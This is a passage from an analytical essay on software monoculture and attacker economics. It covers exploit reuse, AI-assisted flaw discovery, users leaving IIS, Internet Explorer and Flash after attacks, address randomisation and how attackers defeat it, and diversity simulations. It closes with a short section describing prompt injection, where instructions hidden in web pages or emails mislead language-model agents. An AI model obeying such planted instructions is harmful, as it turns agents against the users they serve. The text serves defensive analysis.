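The cost of an exploit affects when attackers adopt a new one as well as which software they target. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) asked when an attacker who already has a working exploit will pay for another. They focused on mass attackers, who target many machines and get most of their exploits from a shared underground supply.

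In the model, if N machines are vulnerable at the start and owners patch them at a rate λ, the number left after time t is

N × e^(−λt).

At 1% a day, 10,000 vulnerable machines become about 1,000 in 230 days. Keeping an old exploit in use costs almost nothing. A new one has a fixed cost C, and its advantage lies in the M machines that the old one could not reach. The attacker waits for a time

T* = (1/δ) × log(C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)),

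where r is the revenue from each machine and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait is longer when a new exploit is expensive, and shorter when it reaches many new machines, which a second exploit for the same version of a program seldom does.

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used up to three years of Symantec's records for each machine. They paired successive attacks on the same machine and sorted the pairs by whether the second attack used the same flaw, a different flaw in another version of the program, or a different flaw in the same version. There were 2.3 million observations.

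Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common pattern for every type of software examined. The crossover described earlier, which occurs after more than two years, comes from these records. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about a fifth used the same exploit. Attackers also preferred flaws that were easy to exploit reliably.

In the main exception, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts they would avoid. This case still supports the argument about effort, because the published exploit for one flaw was almost a copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no extra work.

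For the Red Queen comparison, this means attackers should lag behind a change in market share. An attacker with a working exploit for the old common platform has no reason to buy one for its successor until the old exploit stops being profitable, which may take years if owners are slow to patch. This delay adds to the inertia that kept attackers on Windows. It would not have slowed the move from Symbian to Android much, since most phone malware needed no exploit.

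Frequent updates should shorten the lag. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that the pace of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on how long attackers had known of a flaw. An update that disables an exploit forces the attacker to buy another, and an exploit for a different platform may then be just as good a purchase.

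This evidence has limits. The records end in 2013 and show a delay between one flaw and the next, whereas the Red Queen cycle requires a delay between platforms. The best-fitting ordinary regression explained only 13% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. Allodi and colleagues also admit that attackers may replace exploits slowly because few people have the skill to write them, although that shortage would also produce a lag.

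More recent figures show that old flaws are still useful. Of the 13 flaws on Sadayappan and colleagues' list, nine have identification numbers from 2024 or earlier, and one dates from 2019. CISA added 245 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, by the totals that the security company Cyble gives, and 94 of them were from previous years. (Some of these may be old attacks that only recently came to light.)

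But some attackers are very fast. Garrity found evidence that 23% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in early 2026 had been exploited on or before the day they were published. The median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. This is consistent with the work-averse model, which describes when the mass of attackers give up an old flaw, because the first attacker to use a new one may be a spy. But it makes a two-year lag a poor guide to how long a valuable new product will be safe.

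### Have AI tools made exploits cheaper?

If AI tools cut the cost of an exploit from $2,000 to $500, the attacker in this section's first example would need 50,000 machines worth $1 each instead of 200,000. Some data were available by mid-2026 to test Carlini and colleagues' prediction that cheaper exploits would expose rarer software.

AI seems to have made flaws easier to find. Garrity reports that the number of newly published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. But the number newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, close to his figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

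He also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used the company's AI model Claude to look for flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had entered the public list of flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited one of those.

These figures cover only the discovery of flaws, which is one part of producing an exploit. They also include only discoveries that someone credited to AI, mostly people who wanted the flaws repaired. Criminals who find flaws with language models don't announce them. In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use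 the exploit widely, but Google thought that finding it first may have prevented this.

Even if exploits had become cheaper, that would not test the prediction, which is about which software attackers choose. There are a few ways to look for a shift towards rarer products, but none clearly shows one.

If attackers are spreading out, Microsoft's share of newly exploited flaws should fall. HEAL Security counted 39 Microsoft flaws among the 245 that CISA added to its catalog of exploited flaws in 2025, or 16%. For April to June 2026, the security company SecPod counted 15 out of 75, or 20%. The numbers are too small for the increase to mean much, but there is no sign of a fall. Recorded Future, which uses a wider set of sources, put Microsoft's share at about 18% in June 2026, with the month's 60 exploited flaws spread over 36 vendors. Exploited flaws were already widely spread in 2025, when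 20 vendors in Google's review of the year had just one zero-day each.

Website software accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in early 2026, an unusually high proportion. Most of those flaws were in WordPress plugins, which are much less common than WordPress itself. But companies that specialise in WordPress security have been registering far more plugin flaws since 2024, so exploitation that once went unrecorded now appears in the count. Garrity thinks this explains much of the growth since then.

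Another 28 of the 495 flaws were in AI products, such as tools for building software agents. Many of these products are new and presumably not very common, but they often hold passwords and access keys for other services. Attackers may therefore have chosen them for their value, as they did with firewalls.

Attackers have exploited AI-discovered flaws in both widely installed and specialist software. The full edition of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), lists Windows and the Linux kernel, which run on enormous numbers of machines, alongside specialist programs such as the mapping server GeoServer and a little-known website manager called ChanCMS. There are only 14 flaws and no earlier group to compare them with, so the list can't show whether the mix has changed.

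As of June 2026, nobody appears to have observed the predicted spread to rarer software. That is only weak evidence against the prediction, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw is published. Garrity also expects the outcome to depend on how widely the most capable models become available. Defenders had early access to some of those models and could repair flaws before attackers found them. A better test would record how many installations each newly exploited product has and check whether the typical number falls over time.

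Exploits that are easier to obtain would also affect common software. The Internet Explorer case suggests that attackers will add a second exploit for a common program when doing so takes almost no effort, even if the first one still works. If the additional exploits reach machines that the old ones missed, users of common software will face more risk too, so rare software could become less safe and still be safer than common software.

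## Whether users leave software that attackers target

The Red Queen cycle occurs only if attacks make the common type less common. Android replaced Symbian for other reasons, so the phone case can't show whether attacks do this. Three other products came under heavy attack while their users had an alternative: Microsoft's web server IIS, its browser Internet Explorer, and Adobe's browser add-on Flash. All three eventually became less common, but users were also leaving each one for other reasons.

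### IIS after Code Red and Nimda

Nimda appeared in September 2001, two months after Code Red. Within days, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS". RCPmag's *Gartner* (2001) reports that Gartner analyst John Pescatore accepted that rival servers had needed patches too, but said that patches for IIS arrived almost weekly. According to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, one insurer was already charging IIS users up to 15% more, a decision it had made before Code Red.

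Netcraft's monthly surveys record what website owners did. The figures below for June come from Netcraft (2001), those for September and October from Prettejohn (2001), *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, and those for January from Prettejohn (2002), *January 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*. The next two come from InternetNews (2002) and InternetNews' *October 2003 Netcraft Survey Highlights* (2003), and the last comes from Petreley (2004), *Security Report*. Figures for active sites exclude domains with only a placeholder page.

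| Survey | Microsoft, all sites | Apache, all sites | Microsoft, active sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | 20.4% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| September 2001 | 27.5% | 59.5% | 30.0% |
| October 2001 | 29.0% | 56.9% | 28.5% |
| January 2002 | 30.3% | 56.9% | 26.1% |
| October 2002 | 28.9% | 60.5% | – |
| October 2003 | 23.5% | 64.6% | – |
| September 2004 | 21% | 68% | – |

Microsoft's share of all sites rose for months after the worms. A few large companies caused much of the increase. In August 2001 Netcraft attributed part of it to Network Solutions, which was moving a large system of hosted domains to Windows 2000.

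The share of active sites did fall, from 30.0% in September to 26.1% in January, but this is weak evidence that users left as Gartner had encouraged. In November 2001 Netcraft attributed the fall mainly to Homestead, one of the website builders in the phishing study, which had shut many people out of their free sites in the hope that they would pay. January's share was also the same as June's, before either worm.

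Prettejohn counted 131,417 sites that had moved from IIS to other servers, apparently in a single month, most of them to Apache. These were 1.5% of Microsoft's September total, and Microsoft gained about 712,000 sites overall in the same month. Prettejohn gives no figure for an ordinary month, so we can't tell how many sites moved because of the worms. Zeus and Netscape-Enterprise, whose makers campaigned for IIS users, gained only 1,506 and 1,719 of these sites.

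Many more owners seem to have repaired IIS than abandoned it. Each month Netcraft tested the security of some IIS sites that handled encrypted transactions. In July, 34.7% of them were vulnerable to Code Red, and in August only 2% were. The samples were small (the October percentages fit a sample of 81) and contained different sites each month, but the drop is too large to be chance. Netcraft attributed it to the disruption that Code Red caused and to a new Microsoft patch that closed several holes at once. About one site in ten still had a back door in October.

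IIS did lose share later. Microsoft's share fell by 5.4 percentage points between October 2002 and October 2003. But its number of sites rose from about 10.1 million to 10.3 million, while Apache's grew from 21.3 million to 28.2 million. New sites were choosing Apache while existing sites mostly stayed where they were. The adoption test allows for this, because attacks may also put people off joining a platform. But cheap hosting would have had the same effect. Hosting companies put thousands of small sites on one server, and eWeek described Apache's cost advantage in that market as overwhelming.

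A single company's decision can change these counts much more than the worms did. The 131,417 sites that left IIS were about 0.4% of all sites. Netcraft's *September 2020 Web Server Survey* (2020) attributes a 5.97-percentage-point fall in Microsoft's share of domains to GoDaddy, a hosting company that had moved its customers' unused domains to other software.

### The Apache objection

Petreley used web servers to dispute the idea that popularity attracts attackers, concluding that "quality, not quantity, is the determining factor". If popularity did attract them, he argued, Apache, with 68% of sites, should have suffered more than IIS, with 21%, yet the famous worms had hit IIS.

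But worms infect machines, and the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of machines. If 1,000 Apache servers hold 20 sites each and 1,000 IIS servers hold 5 each, Apache has 80% of the sites but half the machines. Netcraft estimated in June 2001 that Windows ran on 49.2% of the computers behind public websites, Linux on 28.5%, and all Unix-like systems, including Linux, on about 45%. Not every Windows server ran IIS, and Thurrott (2001), in *Netcraft*, first reported this result under a headline about IIS and had to correct it. Netcraft's count also leaves out machines that ran IIS without a public website, which Code Red could infect too.

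Machines running Apache also varied more, since Apache ran on Linux, Solaris, BSD and Windows. An exploit that takes control of a machine usually has to suit the operating system as well as the web server, so the largest group of similar targets for a worm's author was probably Windows machines running IIS, which mostly answers the objection.

Ease of attack still mattered a great deal. Netcraft estimated that Windows had 1.7 times as many web servers as Linux, a difference much too small to explain why Windows had several huge outbreaks and Linux had almost none. *Apache Avoids Most Security Woes* (Dyck, 2001) found that Apache's last serious flaw, one that let a remote attacker run code on the server, dated from January 1997. In 2001 an attacker who wanted to write a worm for Apache would have had to find a new flaw, whereas Code Red and Nimda used published ones. In terms of the formula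 for the attacker's return, IIS ran on many machines and was easy to exploit.

A later study by Google separates popularity from poor maintenance a little better. Modadugu (2007), in *Web Server Software and Malware*, examined about 70,000 domains that had spread malware or hosted browser exploits. IIS ran 23% of web servers in general but 49% of the malicious ones, so an IIS server was about 3.2 times as likely to be malicious as any other server:

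(49 ÷ 23) ÷ (51 ÷ 77) ≈ 3.2.

Asia accounted for part of the excess. In China and South Korea a malicious server was much more likely to run IIS than Apache, while in Germany Apache was overrepresented. Modadugu suspected that people with pirated copies of Windows were not getting all the patches. Criminals had set up some of the servers to spread malware, so the figures do not measure risk alone. Still, if popularity were the main cause, the less common server should not have been so overrepresented among malicious servers.

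### Internet Explorer after the attacks of 2004

In June 2004 attackers were using an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer to infect people who visited a malicious web page. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004) lists seven ways to reduce the danger, the last of which is to use a different browser. CRN's *IE's Market Share Drops, Security Gaffes To Blame* presented the official advice as a recommendation to avoid Internet Explorer.

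The official advice was more cautious for two reasons. Some websites needed features that only Internet Explorer had. Switching also did not remove Internet Explorer, because it was part of Windows and other programs could still use it. A user who changed browsers could therefore keep some of Internet Explorer's vulnerabilities, whereas a host animal of one type does not have the vulnerabilities specific to another.

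The table combines figures from eWeek's *Internet Explorer Dips in Popularity* (2004), Hicks's *Internet Explorer Takes Another Market-Share Hit* (2004), BetaNews' *Firefox Market Share Slips in July* (2005), Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) and The Next Web's *Chrome overtakes Internet Explorer as most used browser* (2012).

| Date | Counted by | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
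|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2004 | WebSideStory | 95.7% | – | – |
| 6 July 2004 | WebSideStory | 94.7% | – | – |
| 29 October 2004 | WebSideStory | 92.9% | 3% | – |
| July 2005 | NetApplications | 87.2% | 8.1% | – |
| September 2010 | StatCounter | 49.9% | 31.5% | over 11% |
| May 2012 | StatCounter | 32.1% | 25.6% | 32.4% |

The one-point fall in Internet Explorer's share in June 2004 was the first that WebSideStory had ever recorded. Its analyst, Geoff Johnston, attributed the fall to the threats to Internet Explorer's users and to people liking the alternatives. Makers of other browsers reported a large and sustained rise in downloads (Broersma, 2004, *IE Flaws Boost Browser Switching*). This is the best evidence from the three episodes that attacks drive users away from a common platform.

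The decline had probably already begun, though. A second firm, OneStat, had recorded a fall from 94.8% to 93.9% between January and late May. That is about 0.2 points a month, compared with 0.9 a month in WebSideStory's June figures. If the two firms' figures are comparable, the attacks more than quadrupled the rate of an existing decline.

The faster decline didn't last. LinuxInsider reported the combined share of Mozilla's browsers as 4.59% on 9 July and only 4.67% two weeks later. Hicks says Internet Explorer's losses resumed in mid-September, when Mozilla had just released a preview of Firefox 1.0 and was stepping up a publicity campaign. Mozilla's supporters gave $250,000 for the launch and a newspaper advertisement. Microsoft had not released a major new version of Internet Explorer for three years, and most alternatives could block pop-up advertisements long before it could do so in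 August.

Internet Explorer lost 2.8 points in the five months after the attacks began and about 61 more by May 2012. Nearly all of the decline came after those first months, when rivals' features and promotion had more time to take effect. Security concerns may have kept persuading some people to leave, and early switchers may have encouraged others. Johnston told CRN that people find it easier to change when they know others are changing too.

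These dates are approximate because the counts differ. In September 2010, StatCounter put Internet Explorer's share at just under 50%, while NetApplications put it at almost 60%. Mangalindan (2012), in *The browser wars are back!*, notes that StatCounter relies largely on page views, so heavy users count for more.

### The end of Flash

Flash played video, games and animation inside web pages. For years nearly every desktop computer had it, and it worked in all the main browsers, so people who switched from Internet Explorer to Firefox were usually still exposed to its flaws. Around 2015 Flash became a leading target of exploit kits, which are ready-made programs that check each visitor's browser for known flaws and use whichever exploit fits.

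By then the use of Flash was already declining. The iPhone had never supported it, and in 2011 Adobe stopped developing it for phone browsers. Websites needed something else to work on phones, and newer web standards let browsers play video and animation without an add-on. Google said in July 2017 that 80% of desktop Chrome users had visited a page with Flash each day in 2014, and that only 17% still did.

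Attacks were one of several reasons for the move away from Flash, and few users made the decision themselves. Browser makers first stopped Flash from running automatically. In 2017 Adobe and the main browser companies jointly announced that they would end support for it, and Adobe withdrew it at the end of 2020.

People kept Flash because some websites needed it, and websites went on using it because nearly everybody had it. Users who removed it on their own would have lost those sites, so ending its use took a joint decision by the browser makers. When they all set the same date for dropping Flash, website owners had to replace their Flash pages, and users then had nothing to gain by keeping the add-on.

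Flash is therefore the clearest case of a common type disappearing after heavy attack, but it disappeared very differently from a host type attacked by parasites. The browser companies moved everyone at once to features built into the browsers, which were also very common, so nobody became safer by switching to a rare alternative.

### Why users stay

An attack makes a platform less attractive, but leaving it costs money too. A firm that considers only those two things can work out how long a switch takes to pay for itself:

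years = cost of switching ÷ ((yearly risk now − yearly risk afterwards) × loss from an attack).

Suppose a firm's web server has a 10% chance of being compromised each year, and a rival server has a 2% chance. If a compromise costs $5,000 and switching costs $3,000, switching saves $400 a year on average and takes seven and a half years to pay for itself. If a free patch lowers the current server's risk to 3%, switching saves only $50 a year and takes sixty years to pay for itself. Patches can therefore keep users on a platform even when the alternative is still slightly safer.

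Gartner's critics disputed how much safer companies would be if they switched servers. Mullen (2001) replied in *Can IIS flourish post-Gartner?* that a company has to keep up with security warnings whatever server it runs. If the administrators who neglected IIS would also have neglected Apache, switching would have improved their security less than the two servers' records suggested.

Users who switch lose the use of anything that works only with the old product. A Microsoft director told Hicks that users who compared the two browsers would stay with Internet Explorer, because websites and business applications worked better with it. Employees often have no choice. StatCounter's chief executive said that Chrome did better at weekends, "when people are free to choose what browser to use", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Google Chrome edges out Internet Explorer. Will the lead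 last?* Users may not have chosen the old product deliberately in the first place. Edelson (2001), in *Apache on Windows as an alternative to Internet Information Server*, observed that many administrators used IIS because it was free and came with Windows.

Microsoft also responded by repairing its products. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) describes the company's internal security reviews and calls to major customers in the weeks after Nimda. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped much of its work on Windows to train programmers and look for flaws. The next version of the web server, IIS 6.0, came out in 2003. At least a year later, eWeek found only one IIS 6.0 flaw listed in a public database, and doubted it was real. Microsoft's share of websites was about 21% in September 2004, almost the same as in January 2001,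 before the worms, even though its server had become much harder to attack.

A biological host such as a snail can't replace the genes that make it susceptible to a parasite, so its population becomes more resistant only as susceptible hosts leave fewer young and their type becomes rarer. But Microsoft can make millions of copies of Windows more resistant in a week, and they all remain the same type. Attackers then have to find another flaw in the same platform, which is the arms race described at the beginning. Severe attacks may even help a common platform keep its users, if they prompt the vendor to make repairs it had put off.

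### Whether attackers followed

None of the three episodes shows a full cycle, in which attacks drive users to another platform and attackers then follow them there. Attackers followed users from Symbian to Android, but attacks had not driven those users to move.

Internet Explorer's decline offered the best chance to see both. In October 2012, five months after Chrome took the lead in StatCounter's figures, attackers were still concentrating their best exploits on Internet Explorer. Krebs on Security (2012) counted at least 89 days in the previous 19 months when attackers were exploiting flaws in the browser that Microsoft had not yet patched. Chrome and Firefox users had not faced long periods of such attacks. Five months is too soon to rule out a delayed move, since attackers in the Symantec records took years to prefer a new flaw to an old one. Internet Explorer also remained the most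 used browser in the United States and Britain.

People who thought the danger had already moved relied on counts of flaws. Prince (2009), in *Security Report Ignites Firefox vs. Internet Explorer Feud*, reported 115 new flaws in Firefox in 2008, nearly twice as many as in Internet Explorer and Apple's Safari combined. Trend Micro's Rik Ferguson made a similar argument, citing 275 flaws in Chrome in 2011. Krebs's days of exposure come closer to measuring risk, because a flaw harms nobody if the vendor fixes it before anyone exploits it.

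Attackers have exploited flaws in Chrome since it became dominant. But browsers' share of zero-days had fallen by 2025, even though Chrome was by then more common than Internet Explorer had been in 2012. If attackers did follow users to Chrome, they found it harder to exploit.

Among web servers, IIS had the worms of 2001 and a disproportionate number of malicious servers in 2007, but by 2013 sites on Apache had 5.4 times the phishing odds of sites on IIS. Apache had more sites than IIS throughout, so attackers could not have been following a change in which server was more common. The apparent reversal also depends on what one counts. A reader of LWN, a Linux news site, calculated in a 2003 letter that Windows had 24% of breaches, the same as Microsoft's share of active sites. SkiifGeek reported in *Breakdowns of Website Defacement by Platform* that attackers defaced more Apache servers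 than IIS servers in 2007, the year in which Google found IIS overrepresented among servers spreading malware. Defacers and malware gangs may have preferred different servers.

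## Randomising copies of the same program

Most users of IIS and Internet Explorer at first kept using them after heavy attacks, so a defence that requires switching to rarer products may not protect many people. Artificial diversity lets everyone keep the same product, because the copies differ only in details that exploits depend on but users never notice.

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building diverse computer systems*, took the idea from biology. They observed that diversity makes living systems robust and that computers have very little of it. They discussed random changes that preserve a program's specified behaviour. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* lists some of their suggestions: adding or deleting code that does nothing, reordering code, varying how a program uses memory, and avoiding unnecessary consistency.

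Randomisation gives each copy of a program an unusual combination of internal details, much as sex gives offspring unusual combinations of genes in the Red Queen account. But the copies still have the same flaws and differ only in the information an attacker needs to exploit them.

Engineers have since developed other methods, including one that scrambles the processor's instructions differently for each copy, so that any code an attacker inserts turns into nonsense. The US Navy developed a system that makes the industrial controllers on its ships differ from one another, according to Chen, Cam and Xu's *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (2021).

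### Hiding where things are in memory

The best-known method is address-space layout randomisation, which works as follows:

1. When a program starts, the operating system puts its code, its libraries and its working data into memory, where everything has a numbered address.
2. Without randomisation, these addresses are often the same on every machine that runs the same version.
3. Many exploits send a program more data than it has room for. The excess overwrites an address that the program is about to use, and the attacker substitutes the address of code that gives them control.
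4. With randomisation, the operating system moves the parts of the program by a random amount. The attacker no longer knows which address to substitute, and a wrong one usually crashes the program.

If n bits of the address are unknown, there are 2^n possible positions, and a blind guess has a 1 in 2^n chance of being right. The table shows how long guessing takes an attacker who can make 100 guesses a second.

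| Unknown bits | Possible positions | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1.3 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 5.5 minutes |
| 28 | 268 million | 16 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 174 years |

These times assume that the layout stays the same between guesses, so the attacker can rule out positions that failed. If the system picks a new layout after every crash, the average time doubles, as it would with one more unknown bit.

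Guessing works best against server programs that restart automatically after a crash. Older computers used 32-bit addresses, and an operating system can randomise only some of those bits. According to Chen and colleagues, Hovav Shacham and his co-authors showed in 2004 that attackers could defeat randomisation on such systems by brute force. Newer 64-bit systems allow far more positions.

### Making a common platform less rewarding

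Suppose an attacker has an exploit for a platform with a billion machines and makes one blind guess on each. With 16 unknown bits, about 15,000 of the guesses succeed, which is only slightly more than the 12,000 machines that were vulnerable to the Witty worm. For an attacker limited to one guess per machine, a very common platform with randomisation is therefore no more rewarding than a rare one without it.

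Randomisation would also slow a scanning worm. If Slammer had needed to guess 16 bits, only one in 65,536 of the scans that reached a vulnerable machine would have infected it. By the earlier formula, its doubling time would have grown from about 10 seconds to seven and a half days. The outbreak would have grown only if infected machines stayed active for nearly 11 days on average, but many sites blocked Slammer within an hour. Wrong guesses would still have done harm, because one infected machine would have reached a vulnerable database about every 14 seconds and probably crashed it.

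Of the four tests, randomisation acts on specificity. An exploit that once worked on every copy of a program now works only on copies with a particular layout. Extra risk should shrink too, as long as attackers have to guess the layout, because a platform with many users no longer offers many identical targets. Randomisation has no direct effect on adoption or reversal, although safer users have less reason to leave. It also doesn't start a Red Queen cycle among the layouts, because they are all about equally likely and none becomes common enough for attackers to adapt to.

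Attackers try to discover the layout instead. If a second flaw makes the program reveal one address, they can often work out others from it. Chen and colleagues also cite side-channel attacks, which infer addresses from indirect signs such as how long an operation takes. These attacks can defeat randomisation even when there are far too many positions to guess.

Getting round randomisation makes an exploit more expensive to develop, but the attacker does that work once and can then use the exploit on every copy. The higher cost can leave only the common platform worth attacking, as in the invented example of platforms A and B. So if both platforms randomise and attackers learn to get round it on each, users of the rare platform may benefit more than users of the common one.

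In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed a design that doesn't depend on keeping the layout secret. A computer runs two or more different copies of a program, gives them all the same input, and watches for differences in their behaviour. For example, if two copies have no addresses in common, an attack that contains one address can work on at most one copy. The other copy will probably crash, which reveals the attack. To avoid detection, the attacker has to compromise every copy at once with the same input. However, running two copies takes roughly twice as much computing.

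### Windows Vista

In March 2006, before Windows Vista went on sale, Microsoft announced that the system would include address randomisation. eWeek (2006) predicted that this would block most of the memory-overflow tricks used in about two-thirds of worm attacks.

Dan Geer saw the announcement as vindication of the 2003 report. He told eWeek that in under three years software diversity had gone "from something you can get fired for" to a product plan at Microsoft and a research priority for the US government. The National Science Foundation had put $750,000 into a study of diversity in computer systems.

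Microsoft had accepted that identical copies make an attacker's work easier, but not the report's remedy of limiting any one system to 50%, and Vista kept everyone on Windows. Geer said that the risks of Microsoft's near-monopoly had not changed, and his co-author John Quarterman dismissed the suggestion that Microsoft's security improvements had made the internet safer.

Attackers had also changed their methods by then. Data from Microsoft's malware removal tool showed that the biggest threats to desktop computers were trojans and programs that recruit machines into botnets. Geer suggested that there were fewer worms either because protection had improved or because worm writers had realised that they could keep control of a machine and make money from it. Because the decline began before Vista, the small number of worms in later years is weak evidence that randomisation works.

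### Simulations of whole networks

Two simulation studies from 2021 tried to measure how much diversity protects a network. In both, each program has several versions written separately by different people, so the versions can have different flaws. Neither study tested address randomisation.

*Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* models an organisation with three servers and ten groups of 200 computers. Each computer in the groups runs a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor. An attacker breaks into some machines and spreads from there. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times and measured the share of applications and operating systems that the attacker compromised.

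When the attacker had exploits for the same fraction of all flaws, ten versions of each program led to nearly the same final damage as one. But as the attacker gained exploits, the damage rose smoothly with ten versions instead of jumping suddenly as it did with one. The earlier example of one and two platforms gave a similar result.

Diversity did help when the attacker had a fixed number of exploits. In one experiment, each version had a 20% chance of being flawed and the attacker had two exploits for each program. Simple arithmetic gives the approximate share of copies that those exploits could reach:

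| Versions of each program | Flawed versions | Share of copies that two exploits reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | 10% |
| 60 | 12 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 2% |

With up to ten versions, the attacker could exploit every flaw and diversity made little difference. Beyond ten, each additional version helped, but by less than the one before. The simulations showed the same pattern. Developers are unlikely to write 60 versions of a browser. Automatic randomisation can give thousands of copies different layouts with almost no extra work, but every copy still has the same flaw.

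In other experiments, diversity increased the damage because the added versions were worse. When half the computers moved to an operating system that was twice as likely to be flawed, the share of compromised applications rose from 36.9% to 45.1%. Ten versions that each had a 20% chance of being flawed led to 1.5 times as much damage as a single version with a 10% chance. Added versions could easily be worse in practice, since a company that pays for ten has less to spend on the quality of each.

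In the study's most favourable result, diversifying applications, libraries and operating systems together reduced the damage by 39%. But the researchers also assumed that the diversified versions were half as likely to be flawed, and that the attacker had an exploit for every flaw. Diversity by itself made almost no difference against such an attacker, so most of the reduction probably came from the assumed drop in flaws.

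In the second study, Chen and colleagues asked whether it helps to keep changing which version of a program each machine runs. They modelled a computer network on the online connections among 6,325 users of the social networks Twitter and Friendfeed. Each program had ten versions, all flawed, and the attacker had exploits for five. The researchers measured how much longer the attacker took to compromise a third of the computers than in a network where every program had only one version, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

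Giving machines different versions and never replacing them delayed the attacker by only 10 time steps. Replacing half the programs every five steps also delayed the attacker by 10 steps. Replacing a program whenever a detector reported an attack caused a delay of 412 steps, and combining regular replacement with the detector caused a delay of 269.

Much of the gain from the detector may have had little to do with diversity. Replacing a program also removed the attacker from it, whereas nobody cleaned infected machines in the single-version network. A fairer comparison would have included a single-version network with the same detector. The detector was also very good. It missed only 10% of attacks, gave false alarms 10% of the time, and was immune to attack.

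Replacing versions regularly could be worse than leaving them alone. This happened when the defender replaced half the programs every six steps or less often, or 90% of them every 14 steps or less often. Each change can put a vulnerable version on a machine that had been safe, so over time more machines become exploitable. To keep the attacker below a third of the computers, the defender had to replace half the programs every two steps or 90% of them every five, which means reinstalling about a fifth to a quarter of the network's software per step on average.

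Both studies used invented networks and invented rates of flaws, not records of attacks. The main experiments in the second also assumed that no two versions shared a flaw. Chen and colleagues dropped this assumption in further experiments and found that it had made diversity look more effective than it was.

### Counting the effective number of systems

*Measuring Software Diversity* adapts a measure from ecology to compare populations of computers. If p is each system's share, the effective number of systems is

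D = exp(−Σ p × ln p).

Two systems with half the market each give D = 2, and shares of 75% and 25% give 1.75. The paper applied the measure to figures from June 2013:

| Population | Effective number of operating systems |
|---|---|
| The 500 fastest supercomputers | 1.27 |
| Desktop computers | 1.39 |
| Phones and tablets | 3.29 |

Supercomputers were less diverse than desktops, even though their dominant system was free and open-source. Microsoft's pursuit of profit, the usual complaint, therefore can't explain this monoculture. The paper concludes that supercomputers are extremely vulnerable and predicts more attacks on them.

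The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves out the number of machines and how well protected they are. Five hundred supercomputers are a tiny population, so an exploit for them would be worthwhile only if each one were very valuable. The paper's evidence of attacks is a criminal's boast that he had access to almost half of the 500. But he had pleaded guilty to selling passwords, and a stolen password works whether or not other machines run the same system.

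The result also depends on what counts as a different system. Counting each version of Windows, Mac OS and Linux separately raises the figure for desktops from 1.39 to 3.97. The paper argues that the lower figure is closer to the truth, because the versions share millions of lines of code. Randomisation makes the choice of what to count matter much more. If a large number of identical programs each had one of 65,536 equally likely layouts, the effective number could be 65,536 for an attacker who has to guess the address, but it would be 1 for an attacker who can discover it.

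### What diversity leaves exposed

Address randomisation gives no protection against attacks that don't depend on a memory address. If a WordPress plugin fails to check whether a visitor is an administrator, an attacker can exploit it wherever it sits in memory. Stolen passwords work on every layout, as do tricks that persuade people to install malware. Those methods account for much of the phone and Mac malware described earlier, and for most of the break-ins to ESXi servers. Randomisation also doesn't prevent correlated loss from a faulty update. The CrowdStrike outage happened well over a decade after Windows adopted randomisation.

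Separate products protect against more of these failures, but they often share components. In the first simulation study, every application used the computer's standard library, and an attacker could compromise an application through a flaw in any library function it called. This was one reason the attacker always compromised more than 20% of the applications, even though most had only a 20% chance of being flawed themselves. Java and Flash created a similar problem in practice, because people who switched browsers usually kept both.

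Even a small shared component can make two platforms much more likely to fail together. In the earlier example, two platforms with independent risks of 10% a year both failed in 1% of years. If a library that both use accounts for 2 of those 10 percentage points, both fail in about 2.7% of years, although each platform's own risk is still 10%.

Products with no code in common can still have similar flaws. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programmers who worked separately from the same specification tended to make the same mistakes. The evidence on commercial products is more encouraging. According to *Measuring Software Diversity*, Miguel Garcia and colleagues examined 2,270 flaws found over 18 years in 11 operating systems, and concluded that combining different systems could greatly improve security. The best set of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows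 2003. But they studied systems that run several copies and keep working when an attacker compromises one, and most firms don't run their computers that way.

Running several products also costs more, as critics of the 2003 report pointed out. Continental Airlines considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations, and Andre Gold, its director of information security, told eWeek that the decision depended mainly on economics. Address randomisation avoids most of this cost, because the operating system does it automatically and staff still maintain only one product.

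## Language models and copied minds

Address randomisation gives a language model no protection against an attacker who misleads it with words. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts by training it on text. One set of weights often serves millions of people, so an input that misleads the model for one user may mislead it for all of them. A common attack is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email for a model to read and follow. Prompt injection matters most for AI agents, models that can run programs or send messages for a user.

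Researchers have measured how often one attack works on several models, which is evidence of how specific attacks are to particular models. Their experiments can't show whether users of a popular model run a greater risk than users of a rare one, because the researchers chose the targets themselves.

### How often an attack carries over

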